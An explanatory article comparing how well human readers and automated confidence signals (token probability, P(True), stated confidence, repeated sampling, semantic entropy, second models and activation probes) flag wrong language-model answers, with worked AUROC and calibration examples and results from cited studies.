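# Human judgment versus automated confidence signals for flagging wrong model answers

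## What counts as flagging a wrong answer, and how is it scored?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text one word or word piece at a time. Its answers are fluent whether or not they are true. Error detection means marking the false ones, ideally before anyone acts on them. A person can do this by reading the answers, or a program can compute a score for each one, often using the same model that wrote it.

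*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports the answers three popular models gave when asked for the title of computer scientist Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT replied that Kalai completed it in 2002 under the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". None of the three models gave the correct title or year. Nothing in ChatGPT's reply shows that it is wrong, since a thesis on machine learning might well have such a title.

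To catch the mistake, someone or something has to flag it, which means marking the answer, or part of it, so that a reader or a system knows it may be wrong. A reader might flag it because they know Kalai's work, or because they become suspicious and check a library catalogue. A system might flag it using a confidence signal, a number that comes from the model or its outputs and should be higher when the answer is right.

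*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) sorts automated confidence signals into families, four of which matter most for the comparison with human readers. Token probability is the probability the model gave to each word or word piece it produced. Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree, either by counting matches (self-consistency) or by measuring how widely they spread over different meanings (semantic entropy). Stated confidence is the confidence level the model gives, in words or as a number, when a user asks how sure it is. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its output.

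If ChatGPT gave a different title for Kalai's dissertation at every attempt, its self-consistency would be low, and this signal would flag the answer. The signal would miss the error if ChatGPT gave the same false title every time.

### Hits, false alarms and ranking

A score becomes a flag once someone picks a threshold and flags every answer below it. Two rates then describe the result:

hit rate = wrong answers flagged ÷ all wrong answers

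false-alarm rate = right answers flagged ÷ all right answers

The hit rate and false-alarm rate mean little without each other. A judge who flags every answer has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Accuracy can also mislead. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who never flags anything is 90% accurate but catches none of the errors.

Take six answers, four right and two wrong. The right ones have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the wrong ones 0.6 and 0.3. Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other:

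| Flag answers below | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.65 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 100% | 50% |

How good is the score itself, leaving aside where anyone puts the threshold? This property is discrimination, and the usual measure of it is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one:

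AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of right answers × number of wrong answers)

Here there are 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer at 0.3 lies below all four right ones, so those four pairs are in order. The wrong answer at 0.6 lies below 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 but above 0.4, which adds three more. So 7 of 8 pairs are in order, and the AUROC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A figure below 0.5 means the score tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

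The abbreviation stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, using the values in the table above. Up to a false-alarm rate of 25%, the toy score catches half the errors, and beyond that it catches all of them. The area is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1, which is 0.875 again. Many papers define a hit the other way round. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a guide to measuring how well people know when they are right, defines a hit as high confidence in a correct response. Switching to this definition flips the curve but doesn't change the area.

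People are harder to score this way because a reader who says only "looks fine" or "looks wrong" gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which make a single point rather than a curve. Joining that point to the two corners with straight lines gives an area of (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2. A reader who flags half the wrong answers and a quarter of the right ones would get 0.625, but part of the gap from the toy signal's 0.875 comes from the reader having only two grades to work with. Comparing the reader and the signal at the same false-alarm rate is safer. At 25%, the toy signal catches both errors and the reader catches one.

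Asking readers for a percentage avoids that problem but creates another, because people use percentages differently. A cautious reader might rate right answers at 60% and wrong ones at 40%, while a generous reader rates them at 95% and 80%. Both readers rank every right answer above every wrong one, but if their ratings are pooled, the generous reader's wrong answers rank above the cautious reader's right ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, avoided this by computing the area under the curve separately for each participant.

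### Calibration is a different property

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. With perfect calibration, answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) computes it by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging those differences, weighted by bin size.

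ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. With the six answers above and two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin holds 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Average confidence there is 0.75, and three of the four answers are right, so the difference is zero. The lower bin holds 0.4 and 0.3, with average confidence 0.35 and accuracy 0.5, a difference of 0.15. The ECE is (4/6) × 0 + (2/6) × 0.15 = 0.05, which looks excellent. But if each answer has its own bin, the same six scores give an ECE of 0.35. Real studies use hundreds of answers or more, so the choice of bins affects the ECE less, but it still matters. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because both add to it in the same way.

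Halving all six scores keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.875. But average confidence drops to 0.31 while accuracy stays at 0.67. All six answers now fall in the lower bin, and the ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.36.

A score can also be perfectly calibrated and still fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 90% of the time and every answer gets a score of 90%, the ECE is zero. But every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate any error from the other answers. Xia and colleagues simulated this case with 100,000 questions, half of them answered correctly, and a fixed score of 0.5. They got an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50.

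Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be poor at detecting errors. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) measured the token probabilities of seven open models on multiple-choice exam questions in English and 16 African languages. In the African languages, the scores were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.43. A standard correction that stretches and shifts the scores reduced the ECE to about 0.05, but it did not improve error detection because it kept the scores in the same order. Starting with the answers they were most confident in, the models could still answer only about 7.5% of the African-language questions before exceeding their own English error rate.

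For flagging, discrimination matters more than calibration. Anyone with some answers of known correctness can correct poor calibration, but no order-preserving correction can improve a bad ranking. AUROC can also compare different kinds of signals. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it for this reason, since models' stated confidences are often poorly scaled and self-consistency scores change in coarse steps that depend on the number of samples. Calibration still matters when someone has to choose a threshold or when a reader takes a confidence of "80%" literally.

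### Judging, answering and accepting

Research that sets people beside confidence signals has given people three different jobs, and the resulting scores are not interchangeable.

One task is judging a model's answer. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation, but not the model's own confidence, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. In Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Complementarity*, people rated the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Both studies asked people to flag errors directly, and their ratings can be scored with hit rates and AUROC, which measures how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues also compared readers with the model on the same answers. They call the difference in calibration error the calibration gap and the difference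 in AUROC the discrimination gap.

People can also be asked to answer the question themselves. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from 420 people and compared their accuracy with that of GPT-5-mini. A person's own answer can serve as a flag, since disagreement with the model suggests that one of them is wrong. But a person's accuracy at answering differs from their hit rate at flagging errors. If the correct option is A, the model picks B and the person picks C, the person is wrong but the disagreement still flags a real error. A person may also spot an error without being able to answer the question, as when someone who could never have named Kalai's dissertation knows that 2002 is a year too late. In six of the nine sources in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, people answer questions, and in the other three they read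 a transcript and judge whether an AI assistant behaved suspiciously. An average over all nine is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of either skill.

The remaining job is deciding whether to accept advice, where a person sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define two failures: over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Both are behaviors rather than feelings. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so surveying their trust can't replace observing their decisions. If accepting an answer amounts to leaving it unflagged, the over-reliance rate is one minus the hit rate, and the under-reliance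 rate is the false-alarm rate.

Unfortunately the field has more than one definition. Under a narrower one, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses, over-reliance occurs only when a person starts with the right decision, receives wrong advice and changes their mind. When person and model agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. Raees and Papangelis lay the definitions side by side, and they part ways on these cases where the final decision is wrong:

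| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |

The second row matters most for error detection because a reader who shares the model's mistake will let it through, and only the broad definition counts this as a miss. The narrow definition isolates the effect of the advice, which designers of warnings want to know, but it requires readers to make a first decision before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected this first decision, but most chatbot readers never write down their own answer beforehand.

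People can get better at spotting wrong answers without getting better at correcting them. In part of Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants judged the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and then gave their own. When the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence, participants became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because they did not know enough to replace an answer they doubted with a better one.

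### Same questions, same tools

AUROC depends on both the score and the set of questions. In Grimbly's study, token probability had an AUROC of 0.82 on all the English questions but 0.54 on the hardest tenth of them, with the same models and method. If a study tested people on the hardest tenth and token probability on the full set, a gap of 0.28 could appear even if the two were equally good on the same questions. Fleming and Lau make a similar point about people, who seem better at knowing when they are right if the task is easy.

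Part of the reason is that a score can get a high AUROC by measuring only how hard each question is. Xia and colleagues simulated such a score, which gave every answer to the same question the same number, and its AUROC was 0.83. This kind of score would help in deciding which answers to check, but it could not tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, and it would be useless on a set of equally hard questions.

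Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that the model's confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high. Ordinary questions would not produce that spread. Their comparison of readers with the model is sound because both were assessed on the same answers, but the absolute figures may not carry over to everyday use.

Access to search can matter just as much. A reader with a search engine can check an answer about Kalai's dissertation in a minute, while most readers without one can only guess. A token probability is computed without any search, so comparing it with a reader who can search would largely measure the value of the search engine. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the short answers they were judging. Jain and colleagues let human raters research online and gave their automated rater a search tool, and both judged the same 1,918 sentences. Xu and colleagues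 let people use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so their human scores measure the judgment of people with web access and perhaps help from a chatbot.

Studies also differ in how many opinions go into each score. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. The automated rater's score also came from a vote, over up to 50 samples per sentence. Someone reading a chatbot's reply alone is closer to the individual raters' 75.1%.

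## How do token probabilities and repeated sampling reveal wrong answers?

At each step of an answer, a language model computes a probability for every token (word or word piece) that could come next. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Automated confidence signals use these probabilities and the variation between runs, because an answer is more likely to be right if the model gave it a much higher probability than the alternatives rather than a slightly higher one.

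Suppose someone asks a model when a small-town library opened, and it replies "1912". There are four common ways to score confidence in that answer: look up the probability the model assigned to the words, ask the model whether the answer is true, ask it how confident it is, or repeat the question and see whether the answer changes.

### Token probability

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens before it:

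P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

If the model splits the year into "19" and "12" and gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6, the answer has a probability of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so using them as a signal takes almost no extra computation. However, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies selling access to their models often restrict access to token probabilities.

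Long answers cause trouble because the product shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer gets 0.81 and a twenty-token answer gets 0.12, though neither is more doubtful than the other word for word. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms instead of adding them up:

average log-probability = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this average and say it has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small reasoning model answering multiple-choice science questions had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.58 with the sum and 0.38 with the average, which is better but still bad.

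Averaging also hides doubt about individual tokens. Take a twenty-token sentence in which nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the token that gives the year has 0.3. The average log probability, converted back to a probability, is 0.93. A sentence with 0.9 for every token would score lower, even though none of its tokens is as doubtful as the year.

One way around this is to look only at the token where the model commits to an answer. *The First Token Knows* (2026) scores short factual answers by their first token alone. Across three small open models and two sets of trivia questions, this method averaged an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for agreement among repeated samples and 0.70 for stated confidence. It needed only one run of the model. The method works much better for short answers like "1912" than for paragraphs.

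Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, make the averaging problem worse. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) averaged four measures of token certainty over whole responses. In all 60 combinations of model, question set and measure, the averages were better at ranking questions by difficulty than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, and the difference was statistically clear in 34. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two scores measure different things. Still, low average certainty over a long response seems to be mostly a sign of a hard question.

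Training after the initial stage also changes token probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's raw language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, at least when the options were labeled with letters. Versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward responses that people rate highly, looked badly overconfident. RLHF concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward.

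Dividing the model's raw scores by a "temperature" of 2.5 before turning them into probabilities largely fixed the calibration on three sets of questions. With two options, this lowers 95% to 76% and 99% to 86%, but answers keep the same order of confidence, so the correction catches no more errors. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

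### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues proposed another signal in the same paper, which they called P(True). The model first answers the question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The signal is the probability of the first option, usually rescaled so that the two add up to 1:

P(True) = p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B))

If the answer "1912" gets a probability of 0.35 for "true" and 0.15 for "false", with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, P(True) is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7. Because the verdict is a single token, the length and wording of the answer no longer distort the calculation. The method requires a second short query and access to that token's probability.

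Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to lie near 50%. Including twenty worked examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also improved it, though less for code and mathematics than for short answers. The models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from smaller models, which is a weakness because P(True) relies on a model judging its own answers.

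Later results are mixed. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.70 for P(True) on open models from 2023. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), switching from stated confidence to P(True) cut the AUROC of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.81 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" resembles repeated sampling, but it gives no probability and may push the model toward a different answer. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested this and similar challenges on four models with 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Some of the models switched away from correct answers, so a changed answer doesn't show that the first one was wrong.

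### Stated confidence

The easiest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works with any chatbot and uses only a few extra tokens. But many models use only the top of the scale, so right and wrong answers often get the same score. In the study of table questions, average stated confidence was between 95% and 99% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it was 89%. Gemini was also the only one of the five models whose stated confidence was much better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

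Someone with access to token probabilities can break these ties. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model write its confidence as a decimal, and looks at the probability of each possible digit d after "0.":

confidence = Σ P(d) × (d ÷ 10 + 0.05)

The 0.05 moves each digit to the middle of its range, so a 9 counts as 0.95. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the result is 0.57 + 0.255 + 0.055 = 0.88. The written answer would have begun "0.9". Confidence read this way had an AUROC of 0.84 on the kinds of questions used in training, and extra training aimed at calibration raised the AUROC to 0.88.

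How a model is asked about its confidence matters a great deal. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared 20 models on two tests. In one, models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and in the other, they chose whether to keep or withdraw their answers. The rank correlation between models' AUROCs on the two tests was zero, so a good result on one did not predict a good result on the other. The tests also used different questions, so the format may not be the whole reason.

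### Agreement among samples

The remaining approach is to ask again. Suppose ten runs of the library question give 1912 six times, 1913 three times and 1921 once. Self-consistency is the share that agree with the most common answer:

self-consistency = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6

This ignores what the other four samples look like. Entropy takes them into account. With P(c) as the share of samples that give answer c, it is

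entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c) = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. If the four dissenting samples had each named a different year, self-consistency would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

With free text there is a further problem. "1912" and "It opened in 1912" are the same answer in different words. If three of the six matching samples used the longer form and a program treated them as a separate answer, the entropy would come out at 1.31 rather than 0.90. Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. An earlier version of the idea came from some of the same researchers, and their 2024 paper in *Nature* applied it to a wide range of questions. The procedure has three steps:

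1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group answers that mean the same. A language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question, and puts them together only if both implications hold.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups instead of over the exact wordings.

The standard version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers. A discrete version instead counts the answers in each group, as in the library example, so it needs only their text. The two versions performed about equally well.

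Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without this grouping. But the grouping can go wrong. For example, a model sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" as the date when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The program put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

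Longer texts take more work to check, because two paragraphs rarely mean exactly the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 fairly obscure people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. If the new answers varied, the claim was suspect. This method outperformed both P(True) and asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true, but it takes dozens of queries per biography.

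| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Almost none |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | One short query, plus extra samples in the stronger version |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
| Self-consistency | Text only | One full answer per sample |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus token probabilities in the standard version | One full answer per sample, plus comparisons of meaning |

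In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) simulated a rule that stops sampling early, as soon as the samples reach a consensus. The rule used about 20 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate.

### How well the signals work on current models

Most figures for the newest commercial models are for stated confidence, because it requires no special access. Cacioli tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions. AUROC ranged from 0.50 for the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, to 0.81 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Average AUROC was highest on applied and professional subjects (0.75) and lowest on natural science and formal reasoning (both about 0.66).

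AUROC can rise from one model to the next because the newer model corrects confident errors or because its confidence better flags the errors that remain. Cacioli separates these effects by looking at questions that the older model answered wrongly with confidence of 70 or more. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77. The newer model answered 83% of those questions correctly, but its confidence still averaged about 91% where it made new mistakes. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80. The newer model corrected only 35% of such errors, but average confidence on those that remained fell from 89% to 81%. Only in the Claude pair did confidence become better at flagging the remaining errors.

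Newer models still are in *EarthRecord* (2026), a November study in which models answered questions about land change from satellite images:

| Model | AUROC | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 71% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 72% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 89% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 87% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 94% | 90% |

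These signals are useful but far from reliable. An AUROC of 0.79 means that, given a right answer and a wrong one, the signal ranks the wrong one higher about one time in five. A single threshold also can't work for every model, because GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong answers had higher average confidence than Claude Opus 5.5's right ones.

Results on other tasks vary widely. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), stated confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.64 for GPT-5 mini, 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A small pilot, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), found an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5, but the model answered 94% of the 108 questions correctly, so that figure is based on about six errors. GPT-5.5 made no errors, which leaves its AUROC undefined. As models improve, researchers will need harder or larger question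 sets to measure how well these signals identify wrong answers.

For reasoning models, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* has the most systematic comparison. It covers three open models and 17 tasks, and tests stated confidence, self-consistency and a plain average of the two:

| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
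| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Self-consistency, 2 samples | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Self-consistency, 8 samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined, 2 samples | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both combined, 8 samples | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Combining self-consistency and stated confidence with two samples beat either signal alone with eight. If the six library samples that said 1912 had an average stated confidence of 80%, the combined score would be (0.6 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.7. The combination must work well partly because two samples either agree or disagree, so self-consistency has only two possible values and leaves many ties, which stated confidence can break. The two signals also overlapped least with few samples. Needing fewer samples reduces cost, because a reasoning model generates another long chain of working for each one. Competition mathematics was an exception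 to the general pattern, with agreement between two samples (0.83) doing much better than stated confidence from two samples (0.67), though on only 60 problems.

Those results all cover varied sets of questions. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) reports a much worse result from October on a single task. Six models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read three handwritten exam answers about happiness and tried to match them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, in more than a thousand sessions with different framings. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and only slightly (a correlation of 0.12). GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable relation between confidence and accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong.

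Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% across models. Stated confidence varied more with the model than with whether the answer was right. DeepSeek V4's average confidence was 88%, but it was right 23% of the time when it saw the answers without any framing, less than the 33% expected from guessing.

Lee's task is unusual because the texts were chosen so that their style suggests the wrong age. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. There were only three texts, all on one topic, and nobody tested how well people do on them. With so few texts, a confidence signal also has little chance to score well just by separating easy questions from hard ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about stated confidence in general, but better evidence about what happens when a question contains a misleading cue, because the cue can raise a model's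 confidence along with its error rate.

### Wrong every time

Suppose the library opened in 1909, but all ten samples give 1912. Self-consistency is 1, entropy is 0, the token probability is high, and P(True) probably is too. Taking a hundred samples instead of ten would not help detect the error, because more samples only improve the estimate of how strongly the model favors 1912.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random draw would have produced a different answer. They state that it does not address errors a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

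Ding's study shows that a model can often repeat the same wrong answer. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, drawing 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, so such agreement was not a reliable basis for accepting an answer.

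The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate on the same questions, but its samples agreed less often, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Agreement was therefore a less useful signal for the more consistent model. Ding suspects, but did not test, that training after the initial stage concentrates probability on one answer without making it more likely to be right.

Some of the agreement between samples was on an option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across the orderings only 56% of the time. Shuffling the options between samples would presumably expose this problem, but it would not catch every wrong answer. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran them, each with their own prompt, though a few of these questions may have faulty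 answer keys.

GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before answering, and it is no longer a current model. Having GPT-4.1 mini work step by step cut the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. A smaller check on newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, found the same pattern as before. Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed with each other more than Claude Sonnet 4.6's did, but 36% of Opus's high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's.

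Ding compared three signals for catching wrong answers on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, the differences could easily be chance, but none of the three signals is strong. Signals from inside the model might do better, and researchers have tested probes alongside sampling on the same questions.

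### Asking a second model

If one model repeats its own mistakes, a different model might not. The idea is sound as long as the two models make different errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much depends on this. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

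false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false claims, so disagreement exposes 80% of each model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 8.8%, and disagreement exposes only 56%. If both models always accept the same false claims, disagreement exposes none of their errors.

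Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using pairs drawn from 15 open models and five sets of true and false claims. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", they found that both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent.

Choosing the second model from a different company helped very little. In this experiment, probes read each model's verdict from its activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. This is because about half of false agreement comes from the product p₁p₂ in the formula, which depends only on how often each model is wrong. A more accurate second model will therefore usually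 help more than one that is just from a different family.

Ding found shared errors between commercial models as well. On the 14 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, compared with about 5 expected by chance. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of 15 shared errors and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, though the Opus figure was not clearly above chance. The models were mostly confident in these matching answers, so self-consistency would have missed them too. On six of the 46 questions, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were wrong. On one of those six, all four chose the same option, which is a shared error unless the answer key is wrong.

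## What do probes of a model's internal activity add?

Sampling, token probabilities and second models rely on what a model outputs. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time with high probability, these signals won't flag it. A probe instead uses activations, the numbers a model computes while producing each token. The probe helps only if those numbers contain information about errors that the answer and its probabilities lack.

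Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, gave an early argument that probes can help detect false statements. A model writes one token at a time and can't revise earlier tokens, so the opening of a sentence can lead it into a false statement. Given the opening "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest. But at the end of a sentence the model has to predict what comes next, and the text that follows a false statement tends to differ from the text that follows a true one. For example, a text that says the sun orbits the Earth may well go on to call this an old misconception. The activations at the end of a statement should therefore depend on whether it is true.

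To test this, Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They ran two open models of about 7 billion parameters on the statements and trained a small neural network to tell true from false using only the models' activations. Each time, they tested it on a topic left out of training. Average accuracy was 71% with one model and 83% with the other, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the weaker model directly, with a few worked examples, gave only about 54%.

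### How to build a probe

Most later probes are simpler than that neural network. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a typical recipe:

1. Collect answers and label each one right or wrong. *LUMOS* takes one of each per question.
2. Run the model over each question and answer, and save the activations at the last token. A model processes each token in a series of stages called layers, and each layer has its own activations.
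3. For each layer, fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activations.
4. Pick the layer with the best AUROC on a separate set of questions, then test the probe on new ones.

The logistic regression has the form

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b))

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, rescaled so that they all have the same average and spread. Training sets the weights w₁ to w_d and the constant b. Suppose there were only three activations, 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2, with weights 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3. The sum would be 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 1.2, and the probe would estimate a 77% chance that the answer is right.

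Real models have far more activations. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) probed Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers with 5,376 activations per token in each. The study used 7,227 questions, so a probe with 5,376 weights could come close to memorizing the training answers. The usual remedies are to penalize large weights and to keep every test question out of training.

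A probe can also succeed by picking up a simple property of the task, such as its length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the length of a programming task alone predicted whether the model's code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.66. The probe reached 0.88, so it used more than length. A probe that reached only 0.66 would have shown very little, because it would have predicted no better than length did.

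A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In the weaker of Azaria and Mitchell's two models, accuracy was 71% at the 20th of 32 layers and 64% at the last. They suggest that the last layer is mostly used to choose the next token.

### Probes against other signals

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared probes with token probability and P(True) on three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. These are the averages over the three models, for a probe at the final token:

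| AUROC | Average token log-probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
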